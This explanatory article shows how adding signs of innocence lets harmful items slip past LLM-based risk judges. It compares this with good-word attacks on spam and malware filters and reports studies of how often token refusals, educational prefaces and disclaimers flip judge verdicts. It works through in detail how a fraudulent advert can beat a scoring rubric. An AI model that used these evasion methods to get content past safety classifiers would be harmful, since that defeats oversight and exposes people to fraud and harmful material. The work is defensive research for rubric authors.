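# How added signs of innocence get past AI risk screening, and how to write rubrics that resist them

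## What a risk rubric is and why it contains excuses

A risk rubric is a set of written rules for deciding whether an item is harmful enough to stop. The item may be a private message, an advert, an insurance claim or the output of an AI system. Companies used to write these rules for human reviewers. Many now give them to a large language model, which reads the rubric and the item together and returns a risk verdict or a score. A model used this way is called a judge.

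Rubrics usually contain rules that raise the verdict for warning signs, such as a promise of guaranteed profit, and rules that lower it for signs in the item's favour, such as a disclaimer, an educational purpose or a company registration number. Without the rules that lower the verdict, a judge would stop a lot of honest material. But the sender of a harmful item can often add a disclaimer as easily as an honest sender can, which doesn't make the item any less harmful.

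### What goes into a judge and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, which in simplified notation is R = P(X, C), where P is the language model, X is the item under review, C is the evaluation context and R is the result. The context can hold instructions, criteria and worked examples. The result can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. It depends on both the rubric's author, who controls C, and whoever submits the item, who controls most of X.

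Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a research team at Meta, describe a more concrete version in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They build the judge's prompt by joining an instruction that sets the task, a policy (the rubric) and the content. Besides the post itself, their example prompt includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and some recent posts. The policy is a series of steps ending in a final assessment, and the model gives an answer for each step.

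The model's output also has three parts: its reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability that the content violates the policy. The system flags the item if that probability reaches a threshold, which the team sets by testing the judge on a separate set of examples. Much of the input comes from the account holder, who can claim any profession in a bio and state any country.

In October 2025, OpenAI released two judges of this kind as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy and an item and return a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so a company that changes its rules has to retrain it, rather than just editing the policy as it would with a judge. OpenAI concedes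 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that judges are slow and expensive to run on everything.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "policy-as-prompt" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. They warn that a written policy cannot fully govern what a model does, partly because the model also follows its developer's instructions, which rank above the moderation rules. Even so, the rubric's wording now determines much of how items are classified, as labelled examples used to, and a badly worded clause affects every item to which the judge applies it.

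Rubrics have a fairly standard layout. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, sets out four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria, and short examples close to the line between harmful and harmless. The criteria form two lists, headed VIOLATES and SAFE. The guide gives 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words) as the best length in early testing. That is about a page, which leaves little room to attach conditions to each entry in the SAFE list.

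### Where companies use judges

Advertising is one of the largest uses of AI risk screening. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* credits tools built on Gemini, the company's family of language models, with much of its recent progress in screening. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. More than 602 million had violations that Google most closely associates with scams. The report doesn't separate decisions made by language models from those made by older systems. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a common format for text adverts, as they were submitted, according to the company's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

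Meta is making a similar change on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on new AI tools, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes as built on large language models. Later that year the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays that report, Meta expects that share to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

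Because judges are expensive to run, companies often screen content with a cheaper filter first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out material in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a judge review what they find. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the delivery company DoorDash for the millions of messages sent on its platform each day. In such systems the judge gets the doubtful items, where context matters most and an excuse is most likely to decide the outcome.

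### Missed cases and false alarms

A judge can make a mistake by clearing a harmful item, which is a missed case (a false negative), or by flagging a harmless item, which is a false alarm (a false positive).

Companies tend to publish more about false alarms. The usual measure is precision, which Meta defines as the share of removed content that broke its rules. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to company figures that Social Media Today quoted. So up to one removal in ten on Facebook, and up to about one in eight on Instagram, was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts these mistakes at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items, so even a share that small could mean many mistakes, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. These figures cover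 all of Meta's moderation, including human reviewers and older software, so they indicate the size of the problem but don't measure how accurate judges are.

Precision doesn't measure missed cases, because it is calculated only from removals. To find missed cases, a company has to check a sample of what it left up. Meta does this for some categories, but many smaller organisations probably do not. Companies learn about false alarms without sampling, because people complain when their posts or adverts disappear. I expect rubric writers to add more exceptions over time in response to these complaints, since they rarely hear about the harm that an exception let through.

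This difference is likely to make rubrics more permissive over time, as authors add exceptions in response to complaints and seldom hear about the harm those exceptions let through.

### Why authors write excuses into rubrics

A company with too many false alarms could add a mitigating clause, a rule in the rubric that lowers the risk verdict when some feature is present. The feature that triggers the clause is a mitigating cue. If the clause is "lower the score when the item has an educational purpose", the cue is whatever in the item indicates that purpose. A mitigating clause is more selective than raising the score at which the judge flags an item, because a higher threshold would clear harmful items along with honest items that have the same scores.

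Some honest material is very hard to tell from harmful material without such clauses. In April 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a group of posts with graphic content. In one, a news organisation posted a video of torture and described it as evidence of human rights violations. Another showed a person peeling skin from their hand, with a caption about infection and the care of skin lesions. The user told the Board that they taught dermatology and had made the post for students and healthcare professionals. A judge with a rule against graphic injury and no exceptions would flag both posts.

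Businesses have the same problem, because honest and fraudulent investment firms both write about returns, deadlines and payment. Google reports that it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, and attributes this to Gemini being better at identifying what an advert is for.

Mitigating clauses can also be much broader than an exception for teachers or journalists. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide sorts messages by severity, from allowed content up to phishing and other fraud. One of its rules is to lower the severity by one level and seek clarification if a case is unclear, so doubt alone is enough to reduce the rating. The policy also has rules that raise the severity, including one that puts any financial harm or fraud at the top level, so an author who copies the first rule would do well to copy the others too.

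The difficulty is that users supply these cues themselves. In the dermatology case, the signs of a lesson were the user's caption and hashtags about nursing and healthcare. They may well have been accurate, but a judge that sees only the post can't check them, and a person with no interest in teaching could write the same kind of caption.

### Additive evasion

Additive evasion means getting a harmful item past a judge by adding mitigating cues while leaving the harmful part unchanged. Spammers similarly padded their messages with harmless words to get past early email filters.

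Adding signs of innocence differs from hiding harmful words behind slang, code words or misspellings, because the harmful part stays visible. It also differs from prompt injection, in which the submitter puts instructions to the judge inside the item, because the added text contains only material that the rubric already counts in an item's favour. Defences against those two methods therefore offer limited help. A filter for disguised words has nothing to decode, and a filter for instructions finds only a disclaimer, which is normal in an advert.

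### An invented rubric for investment adverts

In this invented example, a judge uses a small rubric to score an investment advert. The judge starts from zero, adds or subtracts points for each feature it finds, and flags the advert if the total is 5 or more.

| Feature of the advert | Points |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed returns | +4 |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | +3 |
| Urgency | +2 |
| Risk disclaimer | −2 |
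| Stated registration number | −3 |

Explicit points make the effect of every clause visible. Real rubrics often let the judge decide how much each feature counts, and it may do so less consistently.

The two negative entries are meant to prevent false alarms. Suppose an honest firm accepts cryptocurrency and its offer really closes on Friday. Its advert scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the judge wrongly flags it. If the advert also carries a risk disclaimer and the firm's registration number, the total falls to 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 and the judge clears it.

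A fraudulent advert that promises guaranteed returns and asks for payment in cryptocurrency scores 4 + 3 = 7, so the judge flags it. The advertiser adds a disclaimer and a made-up registration number, then resubmits it. The new total is 7 − 2 − 3 = 2, well below the threshold, so the judge clears it. The promise and the payment method have not changed, and anyone who sends money faces the same loss.

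The judge has applied the rubric correctly. The clause subtracts 3 points for a *stated* registration number, and the advert states one. The rubric doesn't require the number to exist. This deduction alone changes the verdict by lowering the score from 7 to 4. The disclaimer alone would lower it only to 5, and the judge would still flag the advert.

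## Why adding harmless material can cancel evidence of harm

The invented rubric cleared the fraudulent advert because its deductions could offset the points for fraud. Email spam filters of the early 2000s worked similarly, but learned their points from data. Researchers have measured how easily a spammer could exploit them.

### How a spam filter adds up words

Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) described a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam. It scores a new message by taking the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combining those probabilities into one. Words typical of honest mail count as much as words typical of spam. In a passage quoted in Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, Graham presents this as a strength because it keeps one suspicious word from getting an otherwise innocent message marked as spam.

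Filters like this are a form of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It calculates the odds that a message is spam and takes their logarithm, which turns a long multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | honest)]

The first term is the share of spam in all mail. The sum adds one more term, or weight, for each word. Each weight is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is positive for words more common in spam, whose ratio is above 1, and negative for words more common in honest mail, whose ratio is below 1.

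Suppose one word appears in 8% of spam and 0.5% of honest mail. The ratio is 16, so the word's weight, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is +4. Two other words each appear in 1% of spam and 4% of honest mail, so each has a ratio of 1/4 and a weight of −2. If spam and honest mail are equally common, a message with only the first word scores 4, which means the odds are 16 to 1 that it is spam. If the sender keeps that word and adds the other two, the score falls to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and the odds are even.

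The filter's arithmetic is right for the mail it learned from, where the two honest words were rare in spam because spammers had no reason to use them. Once spammers add them on purpose, the words no longer separate spam from honest mail, but the filter keeps subtracting 2 points for each until someone retrains it.

### How many words a spammer needed

Later research usually traces this attack to *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), although that paper cites similar work from the year before. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but learns the weights differently. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

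A spammer who had no access to the filter and had to guess good words from public collections of text needed to add 112 words to beat a naive Bayes filter and 149 to beat a maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 and 9 words, respectively, but finding such effective words took more than 60,000 test messages.

At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to beat with test messages. Some of its negative weights were much larger, and its most innocent word alone supplied 63% of the deduction that a typical blocked message needed. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well the filter would resist someone trying to get past it. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. This made the filters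 more vulnerable, probably because a filter with fewer false alarms has a higher threshold, so blocked spam needs a smaller deduction to get under it.

Only some kinds of padding worked. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because the filters had learned that spammers were already using them. Graham's *Plan for Spam FAQ* similarly says that neutral words can't outweigh incriminating ones, and that a spammer would need words that are especially common in the recipient's honest mail. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found the same pattern in a detector that protects AI systems handling a user's email. Random harmless text did not reduce the share of attacks caught, but repeating the words with the detector's most negative weights did. So the amount a sender adds matters much less than whether it matches something the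 score rewards, and a rubric lists those things in plain language.

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. Before retraining, their attacks got between 63% and nearly all of the previously blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the word list. After they retrained the two filters on examples of padded spam, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. A written rubric changes only when somebody edits it, so a 3-point deduction for a registration number stays at 3 points however many fraudsters start to state one.

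### Hateful posts with harmless words added

Content moderation had the same problem before it relied on language models. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research. The detectors were trained on labelled tweets and Wikipedia comments. In one set of tests, the team added 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of each hateful text and left the original wording unchanged.

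They measured the result with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses hateful texts or flags harmless ones. One neural network scored 0.70 on the original texts, 0.27 with common English words added, and 0.15 with added words typical of the non-hateful texts in its training data. Two simpler detectors that worked on sequences of letters fell from 0.75 to around 0.5. Training on padded examples brought most detectors close to their original scores, much as it had for spam filters.

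One detector hardly changed, and the reason is instructive. Its training data had three classes: hateful, offensive and neither. Most of the non-hateful examples were offensive tweets, so ordinary polite words gave it little reason to move a hateful text into that large class. The added words had to resemble what the detector had learned to treat as the alternative to hate. (The attack in the paper's title also deletes the spaces between words, so it disguises the harmful part as well as adding to the text.)

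Gröndahl and colleagues argue that hate speech detection should work differently from most classification tasks. If a text is half about sport and half about politics, adding more about sport should push the label towards sport. But hateful material makes a post hate speech, and adding ordinary material may not make it any less hateful. A detector that weighs the two against each other can't represent this asymmetry.

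### Summed evidence and strongest evidence

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) explains the problem in general terms using malicious Android apps. Many malware detectors turn an app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker can't easily remove the malicious code without breaking it, but can copy in code from harmless apps. The paper cites earlier attacks of this kind on Chrome's phishing filter and on a detector of malicious PDFs, whose scores for malicious files fell from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

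They show that many of these detectors, including neural networks, begin by adding up a contribution from each feature. Harmless features can then counteract malicious ones in two ways. In cancellation, a harmless feature lowers the same internal measure that a malicious feature raised, so the two offset each other. In accumulation, the malicious evidence remains, but many harmless features, each with a small effect, together outweigh it.

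The alternative is to keep only the highest value on each measure. If S is the original set of features, o is the added set and r is the highest value, then

r(S and o together) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

Adding material can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If a function that steals passwords has a value of 9, it keeps that value no matter how many other features the app has.

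Replacing the sum with a maximum helped less in tests than the formula suggests. The researchers allowed an attacker to add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The change reduced the success rate of randomly chosen additions from 66% to 49%, but an attacker with full knowledge of the detector still got 99.5% of previously detected malware through. This was possible because the detector's last step combined several maxima into one score, and the attacker could still raise the ones that measured signs of harmlessness. All the attacks failed only when the researchers made the final score monotone, so that no addition could lower it. That reduced their best detector's F1 score on unaltered apps from 48.1 to 38.4 out of 100.

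Graham's filter had a similar gap. It kept only the fifteen most telling words, but a strongly innocent word was as telling as a strongly guilty one, so innocent words could take places among the fifteen and offset the guilty ones. To prevent this, a scoring rule has to keep the strongest sign of *harm* and include nothing that can offset it.

Suppose the judge applies the invented advert rubric by taking only the highest score for a sign of fraud, ignoring the two deductions, and flagging the advert at 4 or more. The fraudulent advert scores 4 for guaranteed returns, and still scores 4 after the advertiser adds a disclaimer and a registration number. The honest firm that accepts cryptocurrency and has a real deadline scores 3, so the judge clears it without any deductions.

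A drawback of this version is that weak signs of fraud no longer add up to a strong case. A fraudulent advert with a false deadline and payment in cryptocurrency also scores 3, so the judge clears it, whereas the original rubric would have scored it 5 and flagged it. A rubric author who wants weak signs to add up can keep summing the positive scores, because summing is a problem only when some scores are negative or count as evidence of innocence.

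### Four forms of mitigating clause

Mitigating clauses come in at least four forms, and an added cue does something different to the evidence of harm in each.

| Form | How it might read in a rubric for adverts | What happens to the evidence of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Points subtracted | "Subtract 3 points for a stated registration number." | It stays in the total, where the deduction offsets it. |
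| Early exit | "If the advert is for a free course, return *safe* and stop." | The judge doesn't apply the remaining rules to it. |
| Exception | "Educational material is not investment promotion." | The rules on investment promotion no longer cover it. |
| Overall impression | "Decide whether the advert as a whole seems honest." | The judge weighs it against everything else, by no stated formula. |

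A real email filter once subtracted points for a sign of innocence. In the early 2000s, a company called Habeas copyrighted a haiku and licensed it to senders who promised not to send spam. The senders put it in the header of each message, which most recipients never look at. SpamAssassin, a popular filter, took 8 points off the spam score of any message with the haiku. If spammers copied the haiku, Habeas would sue them for breach of copyright.

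Spammers copied it anyway. In January 2004, Tsai's *Archive for January 12, 2004* advised users of another filter, SpamSieve, to stop honouring the mark. Two months later, Skoll (2004) reported in *Check this X-header out* having cut the SpamAssassin deduction to zero because spammers were abusing it. A third filter, SpamBayes, compared the header with the correct text of the poem, according to *Habeas marked email*, a discussion on its mailing list. That check can catch only inaccurate copies. The same discussion also mentions looking the sender up on a list that Habeas kept, to which spammers could not add names.

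Deductions also build up. Naive Bayes gives each word its full weight even when several words tend to appear together and provide much the same information. A rubric does the same if it has separate deductions for an educational purpose and a teaching tone, since a sender who fakes one will usually fake the other. The rubric's author can work out in advance how much evidence of harm the deductions could cancel by adding them all up and comparing the total with the scores for harm.

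An early exit clears an item however much evidence of harm it contains. An advert that triggers the exit in the table could promise guaranteed returns, demand cryptocurrency and impersonate a bank, and the judge would still clear it. The order of the rules decides the outcome, so the same exit is much riskier at the top of a rubric than at the bottom.

A machine-written moderation playbook contains something similar. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write guidance for other models and revise it after seeing those models' mistakes. For one task, classifying users' prompts as safe or unsafe, the agents wrote 12 files of guidance and a 995-line program that selects which parts a small language model, Qwen3-8B, receives with each prompt.

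The program begins with what the paper calls "early safe returns". If a prompt looks like a request for marketing copy or a blog post, or is a short informal question without certain harmful terms, the program gives the model only the guidance on safe content and stops. The model still judges the prompt and can answer "unsafe", but it does so without the rules on violations. In the excerpt the paper prints, signs of ordinary content writing appear to trigger an early return whatever else the prompt contains.

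Like human authors, the agents introduced these returns because of false alarms. The playbook raised the model's F1 score, which the agents were optimising, from 0.54 to 0.80 on 140 test prompts. Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety classification, scored 0.72. But the test used existing prompts from a public dataset, so the score doesn't measure how well the playbook would work if somebody added a request for a blog post to a harmful prompt. The accuracy of the maximum entropy filter in 2005 was an equally incomplete guide.

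As written, an exception is narrower than an early exit. If a rubric says that educational material is not investment promotion, an advert for a trading course escapes the rules on promised returns, but the judge should still check it for impersonation or stolen images. The danger is that a sender can choose the category. An advertiser who calls a sales pitch a "lesson" changes which rules apply without changing what the advert asks people to do.

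The playbook by Ye and colleagues also has exceptions, and one includes a useful safeguard. It treats role-play as safe only if the prompt doesn't also tell the model to drop its rules or ethics. Someone who has written such an instruction can't qualify for the exception by adding harmless text; they would have to remove the instruction.

The overall impression is the hardest form to find, because it may not be in the rubric at all. Some rubrics include it explicitly, with a phrase such as "consider the context". Others let the judge decide how much each feature matters. In either case, the rubric writer can't calculate how much a disclaimer will affect the verdict, and it may affect it even if no clause mentions disclaimers. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that added text of this kind can flip the verdicts of language-model judges. A rubric writer can find the other three forms by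 reading the rubric closely, but has to test the judge to find this one.

A judge also does not always apply a clause in the form its author intended. A judge told to subtract 3 points may instead become more trusting in general, and one told that educational material is exempt from a single rule may treat it as exempt from all of them.

### Where a language model differs from a spam filter

The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked ignored word order, so a list of innocent words worked as well as a paragraph that used them. A language model processes each word in the context of the others, so a string of unrelated words at the end of a message would stand out. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) therefore starts from the hypothesis that unconnected words will work less well against language models than coherent sentences containing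 them.

That helps a rubric author only a little, because coherent sentences are easy to produce. Lowd and Meek had already warned that spammers could hide their good words in plausible text, perhaps written by a language model. Most mitigating cues, such as disclaimers, are already coherent.

A judge that understands the text can recognise that a warning about losses contradicts a promise of guaranteed returns, and count the contradiction as a further sign of fraud. A filter that sums the weights of separate words cannot do this. But a badly written rubric can waste the judge's ability. If the rubric says to subtract 2 points for a disclaimer, a judge that follows instructions well will subtract them, and a better model may apply the bad clause more reliably.

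In another respect, the comparison with spam filters understates the problem. The words that spam filters treated as innocent were accidents of the data, and spammers had to discover them, which is why test messages made such a difference. The cues in a rubric are things that people generally regard as signs of honesty, so a fraudster can guess that a registration number will look good without sending test messages or seeing the rubric.

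The largest difference is in the remedy. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes earlier defences that split an email into segments, so that innocent text in one is less likely to hide spam in another. Scoring the whole email by its most suspicious segment would go further. That rule suits malware detection, because code that steals passwords does so regardless of what else is in the app.

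Text is less simple, because harmless words can change what a harmful-looking passage is. "I will burn your house down" is a threat in a private message and evidence in a court report, and only the surrounding words show which. The dermatology post that the Oversight Board considered showed peeling skin, and its caption helped make it a lesson. A judge that looked only at the worst part of each item would be very hard to fool with additions, but it would flag both the court report and the lesson, the kind of false alarms that mitigating clauses are meant to prevent.

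## How much added cues move current judges

Researchers measure how much added text changes a judge's verdicts by giving it the same harmful text with and without the addition. Some judges change hardly any verdicts, while others change a large share. The studies mostly use replies from AI systems, and none uses adverts or insurance claims, so their figures are only a rough guide to fraud screening.

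### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of correctly judged items whose verdict changes when someone adds a cue. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 250 harmful items, then clears 30 of those 200 once they carry a disclaimer. Its flip rate is 30/200, or 15%. The 50 items it missed at the start don't count, because the disclaimer can't have caused those errors, so a poor judge can still have a low flip rate.

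Judges sometimes change their verdict when shown the same item again, and the rate at which they do so is called the noise floor. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero is supposed to prevent this by making the model always pick the most likely word. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts between identical runs at temperature zero. They attribute this partly to servers grouping incoming requests differently each time, which slightly changes the calculation. Such small changes can alter a verdict only when the judge is almost evenly split.

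A flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after an edit, is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts change when nothing is edited. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a rubric without changing its meaning, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts. The same judge changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the rubric was left unchanged. On average, the rewording added 1.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

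Noise floors from different studies aren't always comparable. *Style Over Substance* has each judge score an item three times and reports the share of items whose verdicts are not all the same. Weng and colleagues report the share of pairs of verdicts that differ. When one of three yes-or-no verdicts disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs differ, so the second method gives a figure a third lower for the same judge.

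### Nine additions and eight judges

The most direct test of added text is *Style Over Substance*, from September 2026. The researchers took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make AI models answer harmful requests. Half of the replies gave harmful help and half were refusals. The researchers wrote nine short texts to place before or after a reply, six meant to make harmful replies seem safe and three meant to make refusals seem dangerous. They kept the replies byte-for-byte identical.

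Seven of the eight judges were language models, and the eighth was a keyword matcher that served as a baseline. GPT-4o-mini counted as two judges because the team ran it with both a general rubric and a second, different one. DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 were general-purpose models, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were built for moderation. Llama Guard 4 ran in its own format, without a rubric, and the other four models used the general rubric.

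The table shows how many of the harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged it then cleared after an addition, in percent.

| Judge | Noise floor | Disclaimer | Ethical reflection | Fake reasoning | Closing warning | Educational preface | Token refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
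| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 8.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The largest effect came from a token refusal, in which a sentence declining to help is followed by the harmful text presented as hypothetical. With the general rubric, GPT-4o-mini had flagged 291 of the 300 harmful replies. It cleared 58 of those (19.9%, as shown in the table) when a token refusal was added. Only two verdicts changed from cleared to flagged, whereas noise would have changed similar numbers in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same rubric and replies, cleared 0.4%.

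Llama Guard 4 had a different weakness, an educational preface claiming that the material was for a university course. With this preface, it cleared 12.3% of the harmful replies it had flagged. The same preface changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict only 1.0% of the time, so rubric authors can't assume that a result from one judge will hold for another. None of the nine additions had an effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b above its noise floor. The same was true of DeepSeek-Chat, but its noise floor was high enough to hide a real effect of two or three points.

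Asking the judge several times didn't help much. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 was more consistent in its mistakes, clearing 11.9% of the replies with the educational preface all three times.

Two people also checked a sample of 145 items, including 100 flips. They found the content unchanged in every item and confirmed that 90 of the 100 flips were errors by the judge. The other ten came from replies that the benchmark had mislabelled as refusals, though they contained usable harmful material.

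The general rubric gave no credit for any of these additions. Under it, the judge had to grade a reply's content rather than its tone, and an educational disclaimer didn't make a harmful reply safe. So the figures show how far added text can move a judge's overall impression when the rubric has no mitigating clause. A rubric that subtracts points for an educational purpose would probably produce higher flip rates, but the study didn't test one.

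### Tone and claims

Five of the study's nine additions only add commentary, such as a disclaimer or a reflection on ethics. The other four make a new claim, for example that the material belongs to a university course. Across harmful replies and refusals together, the claims flipped 6.2% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and the commentary flipped 2.1%. For Llama Guard 4, the figures were 5.3% and 1.7%.

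Claims matter more to rubric authors than commentary does, since most mitigating clauses give credit for a claim, such as that the sender is a teacher or that a company is registered. But the difference between claims and commentary depends heavily on one or two additions. For GPT-4o-mini, the educational preface had less effect than the reflection on ethics, although the preface makes a claim and the reflection doesn't. The effects of commentary alone were small enough that the researchers call them suggestive.

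Some additions made judges stricter. A disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten harmful replies it had missed, and no verdict moved the other way. A block of fake reasoning had the same effect. A closing warning that the information was dangerous led Llama Guard 4 to correct 16 missed cases. Perhaps the judges treated the warnings as evidence that the material was harmful. All three improvements appear as 0.0 in the table because flip rates leave out items that the judge got wrong at the start.

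The errors were also concentrated in certain subjects. When a token refusal was added at the start, GPT-4o-mini cleared 13 of the 28 disinformation replies it had flagged and 15 of the 34 with sexual content. With the educational preface, Llama Guard 4 cleared 14 of 40 replies about violating privacy and 6 of 18 with disinformation. Neither judge cleared any replies about malware or hacking. The paper suggests that an added sentence blends in with harmful prose but not with text that looks like code.

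That is a bad sign for screening adverts and messages, which are nearly all prose. The results for fraud and deception are mixed, though. GPT-4o-mini cleared 6 of 39 such replies with the token refusal added, and Llama Guard 4 cleared only 1 of 39 with the educational preface added. These groups are too small for precise rates, but they show that a judge can be much weaker on one subject than its average suggests.

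### The same model with a different rubric

The two GPT-4o-mini rows in the table are the most useful result for a rubric author because they use the same model and replies but different rubrics. The flip rate for the token refusal was 19.9% with the general rubric and 1.7% with the other, which told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, convincing and actionable harmful content.

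The general rubric included a warning that a reply which begins by refusing and then supplies the harmful detail is still unsafe. GPT-4o-mini cleared almost a fifth of such replies anyway, so a warning in the rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it.

The experiment doesn't show which change caused the improvement. The second rubric is shorter and has a narrower question. With the general rubric, the judge also has to decide whether the reply refuses before assessing harm, which may draw attention to an added refusal. A rubric author who copied only the instruction to ignore disclaimers might get a smaller improvement.

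The experiment also doesn't show how many false alarms the content-only rubric would raise. The only harmless items were refusals, which are easy to recognise once the judge ignores everything except harmful detail. The set had nothing like the dermatology lesson or the court report that quotes a threat. When a lecture on the dangers of the subject was added after a refusal, GPT-4o-mini flagged 2.3% of refusals with the content-only rubric, compared with 0.4% with the general one. The increase could be much larger on material that needs context.

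### Small models and rewritten text

Other judges have done far worse than GPT-4o-mini. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three small open models on 596 human-labelled replies. Gao wrapped each harmful reply in four additions, one at a time: a refusal, unrelated pleasantries, an educational frame and a fictional frame. At least one of the four flipped 57% of Phi-3.5-mini's correct verdicts, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 100% of Qwen2.5-3B's.

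Those percentages count an item if any of four additions works. That is the right measure for a sender who can try again, but it gives a higher number than a test of one addition. The two Qwen models missed most of the harmful replies before anything was added, so their rates are based on only 47 and 16 items. Phi-3.5-mini's rate is based on 175 items and is more reliable. For that model, pleasantries with no bearing on harm still flipped 18% of verdicts, and the refusal alone flipped 39%.

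Gao's rubric asked whether the reply complied with the harmful request. An added refusal looks like evidence that it didn't, which may help explain the refusal's effect. Gao didn't tune the rubric's wording and acknowledges that it may have caused some of the missed cases. Two human annotators checked 80 of the flipped replies, and in two cases the added refusal misled one of them. After discussing their disagreements, they concluded that all 80 were still harmful.

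Gao also tested a classifier that the makers of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, had trained specifically to label replies. Only 3.4% of its correct verdicts flipped in response to any of the four additions. But an earlier study found a different weakness in the same classifier, so this result may not be enough reason for a company to use a specialised classifier instead of a general model with a rubric.

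*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in three styles: bullet points, news and storytelling. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels in 99–100% of cases. Storytelling raised the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed from 0.12 to 0.36, or 12 more of the 50. In Gao's test, adding a fictional frame around an unchanged reply flipped only 1.5% of that classifier's verdicts.

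Rewriting changes the harmful part as well, so it is not additive evasion. The comparison shows that resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other. The HarmBench classifier's false alarm rate also fell with storytelling, from 0.22 to 0.14, so it became more lenient towards everything told as a story. The miss rates of two other classifiers also rose, by 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly. News style had a smaller effect, and bullet points had hardly any.

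### Why comparing two replies gives larger figures

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report that an added apology can shift a judge's preference by up to 98%. Their judges read two replies and chose the safer one, or called a tie. They didn't decide whether either reply was harmful, so the 98% is not the share of harmful items that an apology gets past a judge.

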